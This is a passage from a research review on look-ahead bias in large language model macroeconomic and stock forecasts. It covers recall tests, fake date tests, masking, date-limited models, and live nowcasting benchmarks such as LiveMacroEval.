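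The 98% also comes from the mildest form of the instruction, in which the system message stated a knowledge cutoff of 2010 and a current date of October 2023, and the user then asked for a historical figure. When the user's message told GPT-4o to restrict its knowledge to 2010, it declined to answer for most later quarters. The few answers it gave were much less accurate, either because it was trying to follow the instruction or because it withheld figures it could recall.

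A test on share prices is more convincing because the instruction was explicit and the sample was large. The researchers asked GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500 on each of 8,460 days and told it to use no knowledge from after the previous day. It got the direction of the daily change right 70% of the time. The index rises on about 54% of days, and no forecaster without knowledge of the outcomes comes close to 70% over more than thirty years. For days after the model's actual training cutoff, it got the direction right 42% of the time.

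### The evidence from embeddings

Some researchers use an LLM's embeddings instead of its answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Lopez-Lira and colleagues computed embeddings for sentences that name a series and a date but stop before the figure. They trained a regression on five years of these embeddings and the actual figures, used it to predict the next figure, and then repeated the process one period later, and so on.

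| Series | Correlation with actual figures, embeddings | Correlation, embeddings of the date alone | Correlation, five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GDP growth | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

The authors interpret this as evidence that embeddings contain memorized information about inflation and unemployment. A simpler explanation may be that the regression is learning to predict a value close to last month's, because neighboring dates probably have similar embeddings. That works well for unemployment and inflation, which change slowly, but badly for quarterly GDP growth, which does not. Last month's value would be a harder benchmark to beat than a five-year average.

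### A Federal Reserve test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found much patchier memory in another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. They asked it for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s and averaged ten answers to each question. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points against fully revised data.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
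|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Claude's figures for unemployment and inflation followed the official ones closely, especially from 1990. Its GDP figures captured recessions and recoveries but missed many quarterly swings. Errors were larger for the early decades, perhaps because there was less old text to learn from. But the economy was also more volatile then, which would have increased errors if the model recalled trends without the short-term swings. Errors roughly doubled in the year before the cutoff, probably because books and papers about 2023 did not exist yet.

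Claude also mixed first-release GDP figures with later revisions. Crane and colleagues asked it separately for the first published and the fully revised figures for 1980 to 2019, then estimated how much weight its answers gave to each official series. When they asked for revised growth, the weights were 59% on the revised figure and 41% on the first. When they asked for first releases, the weights were 66% on the first figure and 34% on the revised one. A model asked to forecast as if it were 2005 may therefore start from a growth figure that includes later revisions.

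For the 2010s, Claude's error was 0.55 points on first releases and 1.07 points on revised figures. The closer match with first releases in the French GDP study may therefore also reflect recall.

### Testing for leaks from the next quarter

An accurate forecast is poor evidence of look-ahead bias, because the model may simply be good at forecasting. Crane and colleagues therefore looked at mistakes in recall. They asked Claude for first-release GDP growth in quarter $t$ and told it not to use data from any later quarter. They then compared two errors:

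$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t \qquad \omega_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - \text{SPF}_{t+1}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the growth rate Claude gave and $y_t$ is the published rate, so $e_t$ is Claude's recall error. $\text{SPF}_{t+1}$ is the professional panel's forecast for the next quarter, made in quarter $t$, and $\omega_{t+1}$ is roughly the part of next-quarter growth that nobody could foresee. If later data did not affect Claude's answers, its recall errors should be unrelated to that unforeseen part.

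A simple regression of $e_t$ on $\omega_{t+1}$ found no relationship. One appeared after controlling for the SPF forecast and for GDP growth in quarter $t$ and the two quarters before it. The coefficient on $\omega_{t+1}$ was then −0.27 for 1960–1989 and −0.16 for 1990–2024, excluding 2020. The second coefficient means that if two quarters had the same actual growth and the same history, but one was followed by growth one point stronger than the panel expected, Claude tended to remember growth in that quarter as about 0.16 points higher.

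In slides on the study, they say skill is an unlikely cause because Claude would have to foresee growth that professional forecasters missed, then use that foresight only to misremember the current quarter. A much simpler explanation is that Claude blends its memories of neighboring quarters. They call the evidence preliminary. The relationship depends on the controls, and even with them it disappears when the sample covers all of 1960–2024, including the pandemic.

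They also asked Claude for ordinary forecasts one quarter ahead. Its errors for 1995–2019 were similar to the SPF's and often somewhat smaller. They were also only modestly larger than its errors when it was free to use everything it knew. If Claude had set aside all knowledge of the quarter being forecast, its errors should have increased by more.

### Mistaken release dates

To imitate a forecaster of the past, a model has to know which figures were already public on a given day. Crane and colleagues asked Claude to imagine that it was 5 p.m. on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, and to name the latest month for which each of 13 indicators was available. They collected ten answers to each question. For any one indicator, most of the ten answers cited unreleased data on only a small share of days, and consumer prices had the highest share, at just under 7%. But the mistakes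 fell on different days for different indicators, so at least one indicator was wrong in this way on 20.2% of days. An error rate of only 1.7% per indicator would produce about the same total if the 13 indicators were independent.

The mistakes were often understandable. The employment report for December 2014, for example, came out unusually late, on January 9, and Claude seems to have expected it on January 2. The opposite mistake, citing old data after newer figures had come out, was more common. A prompt that asked Claude to treat both mistakes as equally bad improved its answers on construction spending but worsened them on consumer prices.

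### Temperature zero and repeated answers

Researchers often set the temperature to zero so that others can reproduce their results. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did so with GPT-4o, expecting it to remove randomness. Crane and colleagues found that it barely reduced the variation in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. When they repeated the same GDP question, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.76 points at zero and 0.79 at the default of one.

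The temperature setting had some effect on the wording. The first 50 characters of two answers matched 42% of the time at a temperature of zero and 22% at one. The economists suggest that other features of large models, such as designs that send each token through only part of the network, also introduce randomness. They advise averaging several answers even at zero.

### Why the two studies disagree about GDP

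Both studies found that recall was best for unemployment and better for recent decades than for earlier ones. They differ most on GDP, where GPT-4o's average error was 0.15 points and Claude's was above 1 in most comparisons. Part of the gap comes from measurement. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report the MAE, while Crane and colleagues report the RMSE, which is usually higher. The GPT-4o test also used first releases, and against those Claude's RMSE was only 0.55 for the 2010s. It was still 1.09 for the 2000s and 1.36 for the 1990s, so measurement doesn't explain the whole gap.

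The prompts also differed. GPT-4o was told to answer from its recollection of facts and gave a number directly, while Claude was told to reason step by step. In a sample answer about the last quarter of 1945, Claude discussed the end of the war and pent-up consumer demand, settled on a range of −2% to −5%, and gave −3.5%, which is closer to reconstructing a figure than to recalling one. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the prompt explains the difference. Neither team tried the other's prompt on its own model, so how much each contributed is unknown. The model evidently matters, though, because Llama 3.1's average GDP error was three times as large as GPT-4o's on nearly the same prompt.

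### Does the memory improve the forecasts?

A model can know an outcome without using it in a forecast. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found early evidence that models do use such knowledge. They chose events that nobody could have predicted from the prompt, so any success would have to come from later knowledge. When they asked for the risks facing companies, based on investor calls from before the pandemic, some answers mentioned Covid. Yan and Tang, in their poster *DatedGPT*, put the share at 6.8% of answers based on 2019 calls. Sarkar and Vafa also found that models could often pick the winners of close elections from the candidates' biographies.

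Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall and forecasting separately. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company and a date, with no news, and offered it "up", "down" and "unknown" as answers. The combined probability of "up" and "down" shows how strongly the model believes it knows the outcome. This probability collapsed after the model's cutoff: in 6,619 questions about later company results, it never reached 0.00001. They then treated a forecast as

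$$\hat{\mu}_t = \mu(X_t) + L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\mu(X_t)$ is what the model can infer from the news, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the unpredictable part of the outcome and $L_t$ is the strength of memory, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect recall. If memory matters, forecasts should be more accurate when the recall probability is high. According to slides by a discussant, *Discussion: A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), they were. For share returns, a one-standard-deviation rise in recall probability strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32%. The link no longer varied significantly with recall after the cutoff, although by then there was hardly any recall left to vary.

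A model that can recall an answer does not always use it when asked to forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the previous two closing values of the S&P 500 and asked what the next one was. It got the direction right on 81% of days before its cutoff. When they asked it to forecast the next value instead, it was right on 49%, no better than chance. Apparently it extrapolated from the two values in the prompt rather than recalling the answer. A model may therefore use less of its memory in a backtest than a recall test shows it has.

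*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested seven small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. Given only the quarter, each model was asked whether first-release US growth was above 2%. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. But models trained only on text from before the outcomes scored as high as 0.64, because their leanings about certain dates happened to match strong or weak periods. A score of 0.6 is therefore not evidence of memory. The seven open models scored 0.66 to 0.83, and six clearly beat a comparison model that could not have seen the answers. They seemed to have memorized which years were strong, but the data were too limited to show whether they had memorized individual quarters.

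All seven models date from 2024, as do Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both Llamas and the tested version of GPT-4o. Earlier research cited by Arunkumar and colleagues found that models memorize more when they are larger and when the same text appears more often in their training data. Today's much larger models have probably memorized at least as much, but no comparable test of a 2026 model appears to have come out yet.

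Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether the memory improved real-time GDP nowcasts. The models read statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and scored them on topics such as inflation risk, and a regression combined the scores with ordinary data. Nowcasts using models that could have memorized the outcomes had an RMSE between 3.4% lower and 0.9% higher than those using a model that could not. With 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, detecting a 3.4% difference would take roughly 330 quarters, or more than 80 years of GDP figures.

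## Can a test on past data be made fair?

To keep later information out of a backtest, some researchers tell the model to ignore it, hide the names and dates that might trigger recall, or train a new model on older text only. Others instead measure how much later information affects the forecasts. The backtests of US inflation and French GDP used the easiest method, an instruction in the prompt to ignore later information.

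### Telling a model to ignore what came later

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, prompted GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B to answer as if they had an earlier knowledge cutoff, and asked them three types of question. Some were about facts that had changed, such as who the US president was. Others were about words that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010, before the video app existed. The hardest were about the indirect effects of later events. With a 2018 cutoff, for example, the correct year for the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened.

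The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time for facts and 70% for word meanings, but only 19.2% for indirect effects. Forecasting is most like the Olympics question, because training data about the pandemic changes a model's growth forecast for 2020 even when the prompt doesn't mention the pandemic. Models that reason before answering did better on questions about indirect effects. With the same prompt, the success rate was 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48% for OpenAI's o3, but only 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14% for GPT-4o.

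*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved the instruction by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years. On the questions about indirect effects, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 51% to 66%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the share to 25%, perhaps because open-ended reasoning brings up later events. That is hard to reconcile with the success of the reasoning models, although step-by-step prompting made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before it answers.

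These success rates depend on the setup. GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the indirect questions in the first study and 57% in the second, by the same measure and with the same basic instruction. Asai and colleagues used only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff, which may explain part of the gap. Even in GPT-4o's best result, a third of its answers were wrong, which is too much leakage for a backtest that covers a recession.

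### The fake date tests

The Olympics question has a correct answer for a model with a 2018 cutoff, but a forecast has none, because nobody knows what the model would have predicted without the later information. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Bank of Russia economists Eliseev and Seleznev get around this by giving a model the same statistics twice, once with their true date and once as if it were 2030, and comparing the forecasts. If the model relies only on the statistics and general economic principles, the two sets of forecasts should match.

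This is one of their prompt pairs:

| Part of the prompt | True date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Use no knowledge from after | May 15, 2002 | May 15, 2002 |
| Today's date | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Latest annual GDP growth | 3.6% (Q1 2005) | 3.6% (Q4 2029) |
| Latest annual inflation | 3.5% (April 2005) | 3.5% (January 2030) |
| Forecast the interest rate on | May 15, 2006 | February 15, 2031 |

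The knowledge cutoff is three years before the true date, so that neither version should draw on recent background. In a sample answer to the true-date prompt, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 predicted a rate of 5.0%, with the explanation that the Fed had usually raised rates in quarter-point steps in the 1990s and that eight such steps would add two points. The actual rate that day was 5%. We can't tell from the explanation whether the prediction came from good reasoning or from memorized data.

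Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and none of them reasons at length before answering. The models forecast the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth one year ahead from 80 quarterly dates between May 2005 and February 2025. The economists collected 100 forecasts per date for each version of the prompt, and compared the two sets using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

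$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{true}}(x) - F_{\text{fake}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of forecasts at or below $x$. If 80% of the true-date forecasts are at or below 1%, but only 30% of the fake-date ones are, $D$ is at least 0.5. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, they ran a permutation test, shuffling the 200 forecasts into two random groups 10,000 times and counting how often the groups differed by at least as much. Since testing 80 dates gives 80 chances of a false alarm, they also applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 80.

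All three models failed for all three variables. No corrected p-value was above 0.008, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give. A model fails if its forecasts clearly differ at even one date, and these models' forecasts differed at many.

The gaps were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic. In November 2008, for example, the interest rate was 1%, annual GDP growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. When given the true date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession. When given the fake date, they put more weight on the risk of rising inflation, and all their forecasts were higher. DeepSeek's true-date explanations did not always mention real events from the period, and many would have looked like genuine forecasts without the very different fake-date explanations for comparison. The word counts in the French GDP study could have missed this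 kind of influence.

### Knowing the past better than the present

Some of the background knowledge a model uses when given a past date is legitimate. A real forecaster in May 2021 knew about the pandemic, and all three models used it when they forecast from that date. But an LLM's training data contains far more about 2021 than about the months just before a forecast made today, which may fall after its knowledge cutoff. A backtest can therefore overstate how well the model will forecast in the future, even if nothing leaks from after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev call this distortion context bias. Letting the model search the web may restore some of the missing background.

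The second fake date test allows the model to use this background. It moves the knowledge cutoff to the true date, so both prompts in the example would say May 15, 2005. If a model has passed the first test, a gap in the second points to context bias. All three models failed both tests, so the second result shows only that at least one of the two biases is present.

Some answers show that a model has used information from after the forecast date, though this doesn't necessarily make the forecast accurate. When Qwen3 forecast inflation as if it were August 2008, it cited the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009". It still predicted inflation of 2.1% for July 2009, when prices were about 2% lower than a year earlier.

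Eliseev and Seleznev warn that either result can mislead. A model would pass if the same later information leaked into both versions. It might fail because it reacts to the date itself, or because it treats today's date as the cutoff. To check how much the date alone matters, they set the cutoff to August 2025 and moved the fake date forward in steps to 2035. Kimi-K2's forecasts stayed fairly stable. Qwen3's forecasts of GDP growth varied with the month of the year. With statistics from February 2025, its forecasts shifted about as much between future dates as between the true and fake ones. For most other dates, the gap between the forecasts for the true and fake dates was much larger, so sensitivity to dates explains only some of the failures.

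The models also received only three statistics, and their forecasts might depend less on the date if they had more data. If a model passed the first test, its fake-date forecasts could serve as a fairer backtest because they would contain neither bias. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest this possibility but don't yet have a model to try it on.

### Do forecasts improve where recall is stronger?

The fake date tests compare forecasts with each other, not with outcomes, so they don't show how much either bias improves accuracy. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* does examine accuracy, using the recall probabilities from Llama 3.3 70B. These can be very high for well-known events. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. When asked about that day without being given any news, the model gave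 "up" a probability of 0.9999.

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a regression of this form:

$$r_{i,t+1} = \varphi S_{it} + \eta R_{i,t+1} + \delta\,(S_{it} \times R_{i,t+1}) + \text{controls} + u_{i,t+1}$$

The return on company $i$'s shares the next day is $r_{i,t+1}$. $S_{it}$ is the model's reading of a headline, scored 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad, and $R_{i,t+1}$ is the recall probability. A reading one step higher goes with a return higher by $\varphi + \delta R_{i,t+1}$. This increase was estimated at 0.14% where the model recalled nothing and 0.30% where it was certain of the outcome. A positive $\delta$ means that the forecasts work better where recall is stronger, which Gao, Jiang and Yan interpret as memory leaking into the forecasts. A second test, which predicted companies' investment spending from their calls with investors, also gave a positive $\delta$, but it was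 barely statistically significant.

The argument adds one term to the earlier model of a contaminated forecast:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $L_t$ is again the strength of memory. The new term $\gamma$ is the extent to which the model uses its memory when forecasting, and it is zero if the model never does. For a given $L_t$, a regression of outcomes on forecasts has the slope

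$$\frac{\sigma_\mu^2 + \gamma L_t\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \gamma^2 L_t^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_\mu^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome. The slope is 1 if no memory gets in and above 1 if some does, but it does not keep rising. If the unpredictable part has three times the variance of the predictable part, the slope peaks at 1.5 when $\gamma L_t$ is one third. It is back at 1 when $\gamma L_t$ is 1, since the forecast then equals the outcome. The test could therefore miss near-perfect recall. The proof avoids this by assuming that the slope never falls as recall rises, which researchers can check by estimating it separately for low, medium and high recall.

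A positive $\delta$ could also arise because the days a model is most likely to remember are those the press covered heavily, which are often days of large price moves. On such days, a correct reading of the headline would go with a larger return even without any memory. The 2024 data can't rule this out, because recall was close to zero for every headline after the cutoff. But a reading one step more favorable still went with a 0.44% higher return in 2024, compared with 0.21% over 2012–2023, so memory was probably not the main source of the model's success.

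The test would be hard to use on macroeconomic forecasts. Gao, Jiang and Yan had 91,357 headlines, while there are fewer than 150 quarters of US GDP growth since 1990. The test also works only if a model's recall varies from period to period, and GPT-4o recalls unemployment figures so well that its recall may vary too little.

### Hiding names and dates

Masking removes company names, dates and other identifying details from a text before the model reads it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for a valid test with masked data. First, the model's knowledge of later events must no longer be able to change its answer. Second, the model must still do better than a simple benchmark, because a poor score could just mean that the masking removed information needed for the forecast.

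The first condition is hard to meet. In one test, researchers removed every name, number, place and date from the opening of a company's call with investors. The remaining text mentioned order backlogs, a retail division, design centers and a change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft from every one of their masked calls, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93% of the time. Masking may have failed even when a model can't name the company, because the model could still recognize the industry or the state of the economy and draw on what it remembers about those.

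Glasserman and Lin got a more encouraging result with news headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that the model's forecasts of share returns within its training period were better when the headlines were anonymized. If hindsight about named companies had been the main influence, removing the names should have made the forecasts worse. Glasserman and Lin suggest that a model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its processing of the news in the headline, and that this reduced accuracy by more than hindsight improved it.

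The two findings are compatible. GPT-4o can often work out which company a text is about, but knowing the company doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. A single headline also contains far fewer clues than the opening of a call. Still, Glasserman and Lin's comparison shows only the net result of two opposing effects, so some look-ahead bias may have affected the results from the original headlines.

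Masking is less promising for macroeconomic data because the figures can reveal the date. GDP collapsed and rebounded in 2020 as in no other period, and removing the figures would leave the model with nothing to forecast from. Eliseev and Seleznev's fake date is also a kind of masking, and they acknowledge that a model might match the statistics to the actual period.

Developers can also train a model further to make it "forget" later events. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from its answers whether the information is gone or the model has only learned not to reveal it.

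### Models trained only on older text

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan have developed an econometric framework for using LLMs in research. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, it identifies one threat to valid results as training leakage, which occurs when the model's training data includes texts from the researcher's sample. Lopez-Lira and colleagues think ruling out leakage is not enough, because a model can also assess an old article with hindsight gained from other texts. A model trained only on text from before the forecast date avoids both problems.

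He, Lv, Manela and Wu built two early families of such date-limited models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with knowledge cutoffs that begin in 1999. Sarkar built another, StoriesLM. More recently, Yan and Tang trained twelve versions of DatedGPT, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train on A100 chips.

Limiting the main training text by date is fairly easy, because web archives record when they collected each page. Teaching the model to follow instructions without exposing it to later knowledge is harder, because the usual training examples often contain answers written by recent LLMs. Yan and Tang had a current model write new examples from each year's documents. They allowed it to use only words from the source document and simple connecting words, and discarded any example that used other words.

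The largest date-limited models so far are from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026). They have 4 billion parameters, were trained on 1 trillion tokens, and cover each year from 2013 to 2024. Kelly and colleagues argue that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance very little, and that earlier date-limited models were weak mainly because they were small. Across seven tests of common sense and language comprehension, their 2024 version averaged 58%, compared with 49% for ChronoGPT. But Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of about the same size, averaged 69%. The gap was much wider on easy science questions, where the 2024 version scored 54% and Gemma scored 82%.

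In Yan and Tang's comparison, both DatedGPT and the instruction-following version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored between 23% and 24% on MMLU, a broad four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. Models like these can judge whether a headline is good or bad news, but they can't replace GPT-4o, let alone a leading 2026 model, in a test of reasoning about monetary policy.

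They are more useful for measuring look-ahead bias, since researchers can compare versions of the same model. Yan and Tang had each version of DatedGPT classify company headlines from the following year, then had the 2024 version classify all 61,290 headlines. The link between the classifications and next-day returns was about 17% stronger for the 2024 version. The same comparison with Kelly and colleagues' base models showed a difference of about 10%.

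Later training data does not always help, though. When Kelly and colleagues built share portfolios from their models' embeddings of news articles, the date-limited versions did at least as well as versions trained through 2024. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for the same months from time-series foundation models trained on share returns up to successive year-ends. With US training data, models whose training data included later returns were less accurate in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. With worldwide data, they were typically slightly more accurate for the US market.

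Chen and colleagues conclude that training on later data breaks the rules of a backtest but does not prove that the backtest overstates accuracy. But their models were not trained on articles that stated what happened, so they had less opportunity than an LLM to recall outcomes.

An easier option is to compare existing models with different training cutoffs. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o's training data could include the outcomes for months between the two cutoffs, so its lead should be wider in those months if memory matters. GPT-4o is also the stronger model, so a lead alone would not show that memory helped.

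### Waiting for new data

A test on data from after the model's training cutoff needs none of these corrections, provided the cutoff date is right. Eliseev and Seleznev consider stated cutoffs too vague and would start the test from the model's release date. That is safer, but it leaves even fewer outcomes to test against.

Many studies therefore report a long backtest as their main result and add a few post-cutoff outcomes as a check. If accuracy is similar in both periods, they take this as a sign that memory played no part. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why that is unjustified. Suppose a model predicts the direction of inflation correctly 70% of the time in a backtest, but would be right only 60% of the time without its memory. A researcher would need about 170 post-cutoff outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 14 years of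 monthly figures or more than 40 years of quarterly ones. Developers replace their models long before then. Adding countries or variables helps less than it seems to, because a single oil shock can affect them all.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend making the post-cutoff results the main analysis if there are enough of them to be informative. If there are too few, those results can't be used to confirm that the backtest is reliable either.

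| Approach | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later information | The model follows it | Often fails for indirect effects of later events |
| Fake date tests | Forecasts don't depend on the date itself | Don't measure the effect on accuracy |
| Recall-interaction test | A large sample in which recall varies | Well-remembered days may differ in other ways |
| Masking | The text doesn't reveal the company or period | Small clues, or the figures themselves, can reveal both |
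| Date-limited models | Correct dates on all training text | Much weaker than leading LLMs |
| Post-cutoff tests | Many outcomes after the cutoff | Few outcomes for any one model |

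## How accurate are they before the figures are published?

Two live tests have run long enough to produce results on US economic data. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, forecast inflation without access to web search. In the second, LiveMacroEval, four models from 2025 forecast sixteen indicators and could search the web.

### The same prompt in a backtest and live

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo the same question every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025: what would year-over-year consumer price inflation be in the current month and each of the next twelve? The wording was close to that of the PaLM study. They later ran a backtest with the same prompt, telling the model to pretend that the date was between January 2019 and April 2024. Their benchmark was the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast, which uses daily oil prices, weekly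 gasoline prices and recent inflation figures.

The table compares monthly averages of the two sets of nowcasts. OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge cutoff as April 2023 when it announced the model, so the second row tests nowcasts for a period after the cutoff. The RMSEs are the square roots of the published squared errors.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo, RMSE | Cleveland Fed, RMSE | Ratio of squared errors | GPT-4 Turbo, wrong direction | Cleveland Fed, wrong direction |
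|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, Jan 2019–Apr 2023 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest, May 2023–Apr 2024 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live, May 2024–Jun 2025 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in the live test, but inflation was also much steadier by then. Alam and colleagues therefore prefer the ratio, which shows that the model did much worse relative to the Cleveland Fed once the answers could no longer have been in its training data. In the live period, the model got the direction of the monthly change in inflation wrong about half the time. Its forecasts for the following year hardly changed from month to month, regardless of what inflation had done.

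The backtest also contained a likely leak. When the prompt gave a date in May 2021, 17.5% of the inflation forecasts for May 2022 were exactly 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.5%.

Context bias may explain part of the decline after the cutoff. By June 2025, the latest inflation figures the model could have been trained on were at least a year and a half old, while the Cleveland Fed's were a few weeks old. The live test therefore shows that an LLM without current data is a poor nowcaster, but it is weaker evidence about one that can look up the latest figures. Alam and colleagues tried adding the top ten Bing results to the prompt, which made the forecasts move more but did not necessarily make them more accurate. They published every live prompt and answer on the website AI Inflation Expectations.

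### How LiveMacroEval works

For LiveMacroEval, Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B. Every hour, each model received two prompts that together covered all sixteen indicators, and it could run several searches before answering with a line of numbers. The main results cover figures released between December 1, 2025 and May 5, 2026.

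The indicators fall into four groups:

- **Production:** GDP, industrial production, durable goods orders, and the ISM manufacturing index, which comes from a monthly survey of purchasing managers.
- **Demand and prices:** consumer prices (CPI), producer prices, the PCE price index that the Federal Reserve uses for its inflation target, consumer spending, retail sales, and the ISM services index.
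- **Labor:** the monthly change in payrolls and the unemployment rate.
- **Housing:** building permits, housing starts, and sales of new and existing homes.

The main benchmark is the Bloomberg consensus. Three indicators also have nowcasts from regional Federal Reserve banks: Atlanta, New York and St. Louis for GDP, Cleveland for CPI and Chicago for unemployment. The last benchmark is an automatic ARIMA model, which makes one forecast at the start of each period and never updates it, so an agent that reads the news for weeks afterwards should beat it easily.

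### A score based on stock prices

Sixteen forecast errors are hard to combine because they are in different units. Adding up the squared errors gives existing home sales 45% of the total because they are measured in thousands of homes. Dividing each error by the indicator's typical size gives producer prices 42% and CPI 0.1%, because monthly changes in producer prices are often close to zero. Zhao and colleagues instead weight each indicator by how strongly it moves the stock market.

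For an indicator $i$ with released figure $X_i$, consensus $X_i^c$ and past surprises of standard deviation $\sigma_i$, they write the surprise as

$$S_i = \frac{X_i - X_i^c}{\sigma_i}$$

They then estimate how S&P 500 futures respond, from five minutes before a release to thirty minutes after it:

$$r = \beta_i S_i + u$$

Here $r$ is the return on the futures and $u$ is the part of that return that the surprise does not explain. The estimates of $\beta_i$ come from releases between 2010 and October 2025 and stay fixed during the live test. A CPI surprise of one standard deviation lowers the futures by about 0.11%, while an equally large surprise in existing home sales moves them by less than 0.01%.

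An agent's last nowcast before the release, $\hat{X}_i$, implies a surprise $\hat{S}_i = (\hat{X}_i - X_i^c)/\sigma_i$ and therefore a return $\hat{r}_i = \beta_i \hat{S}_i$. The LiveMacro score compares the agent's squared errors in predicting returns with those of the consensus, which by definition predicts no surprise and a return of zero:

$$\text{LiveMacro score} = \frac{\sum r_i^2 - \sum (r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}{\sum r_i^2 + \sum (r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}$$

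When several figures come out at the same time, their predicted returns are added together. A score of zero means the nowcasts did as well as the consensus, and a positive score means they did better. The maximum score of +1 requires predicting stock returns perfectly. Even perfect nowcasts would score lower, because stocks also move for other reasons. The paper's figures for July and August 2026 imply that perfect nowcasts would have scored less than 0.6 in that period.

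The weighting also concentrates the test on a few indicators. CPI and the ISM manufacturing index carry 61% of the weight, and the sixteen indicators are equivalent to about 4.7 equally weighted ones by the paper's calculation.

### A tie with the consensus

The last column of this table converts each score into the agent's squared error relative to the consensus.

| Forecaster | LiveMacro score | Squared error in predicted returns, relative to consensus |
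|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 0.8% lower |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 6% higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 6% higher |
| Automatic ARIMA | −0.118 | 27% higher |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 28% higher |

GPT-5's lead over the consensus is small enough to call a tie, and its 90% confidence interval includes zero. The interval accounts only for uncertainty in the stock market weights, not for which releases were in the sample. There were fewer than 80 releases, and a different six months could have produced a different ranking.

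The tie also depends on a few good forecasts. Zhao and colleagues split each score into contributions from the individual indicators. GPT-5 gained 0.009 from the ISM manufacturing index and another 0.009 from CPI, so without either one its total would have been negative. Its score also drops to −0.010 if its last five nowcasts are used instead of only the final one. With the median nowcast from the day before each release, it scores −0.017 and falls behind Qwen3-235B, at −0.007.

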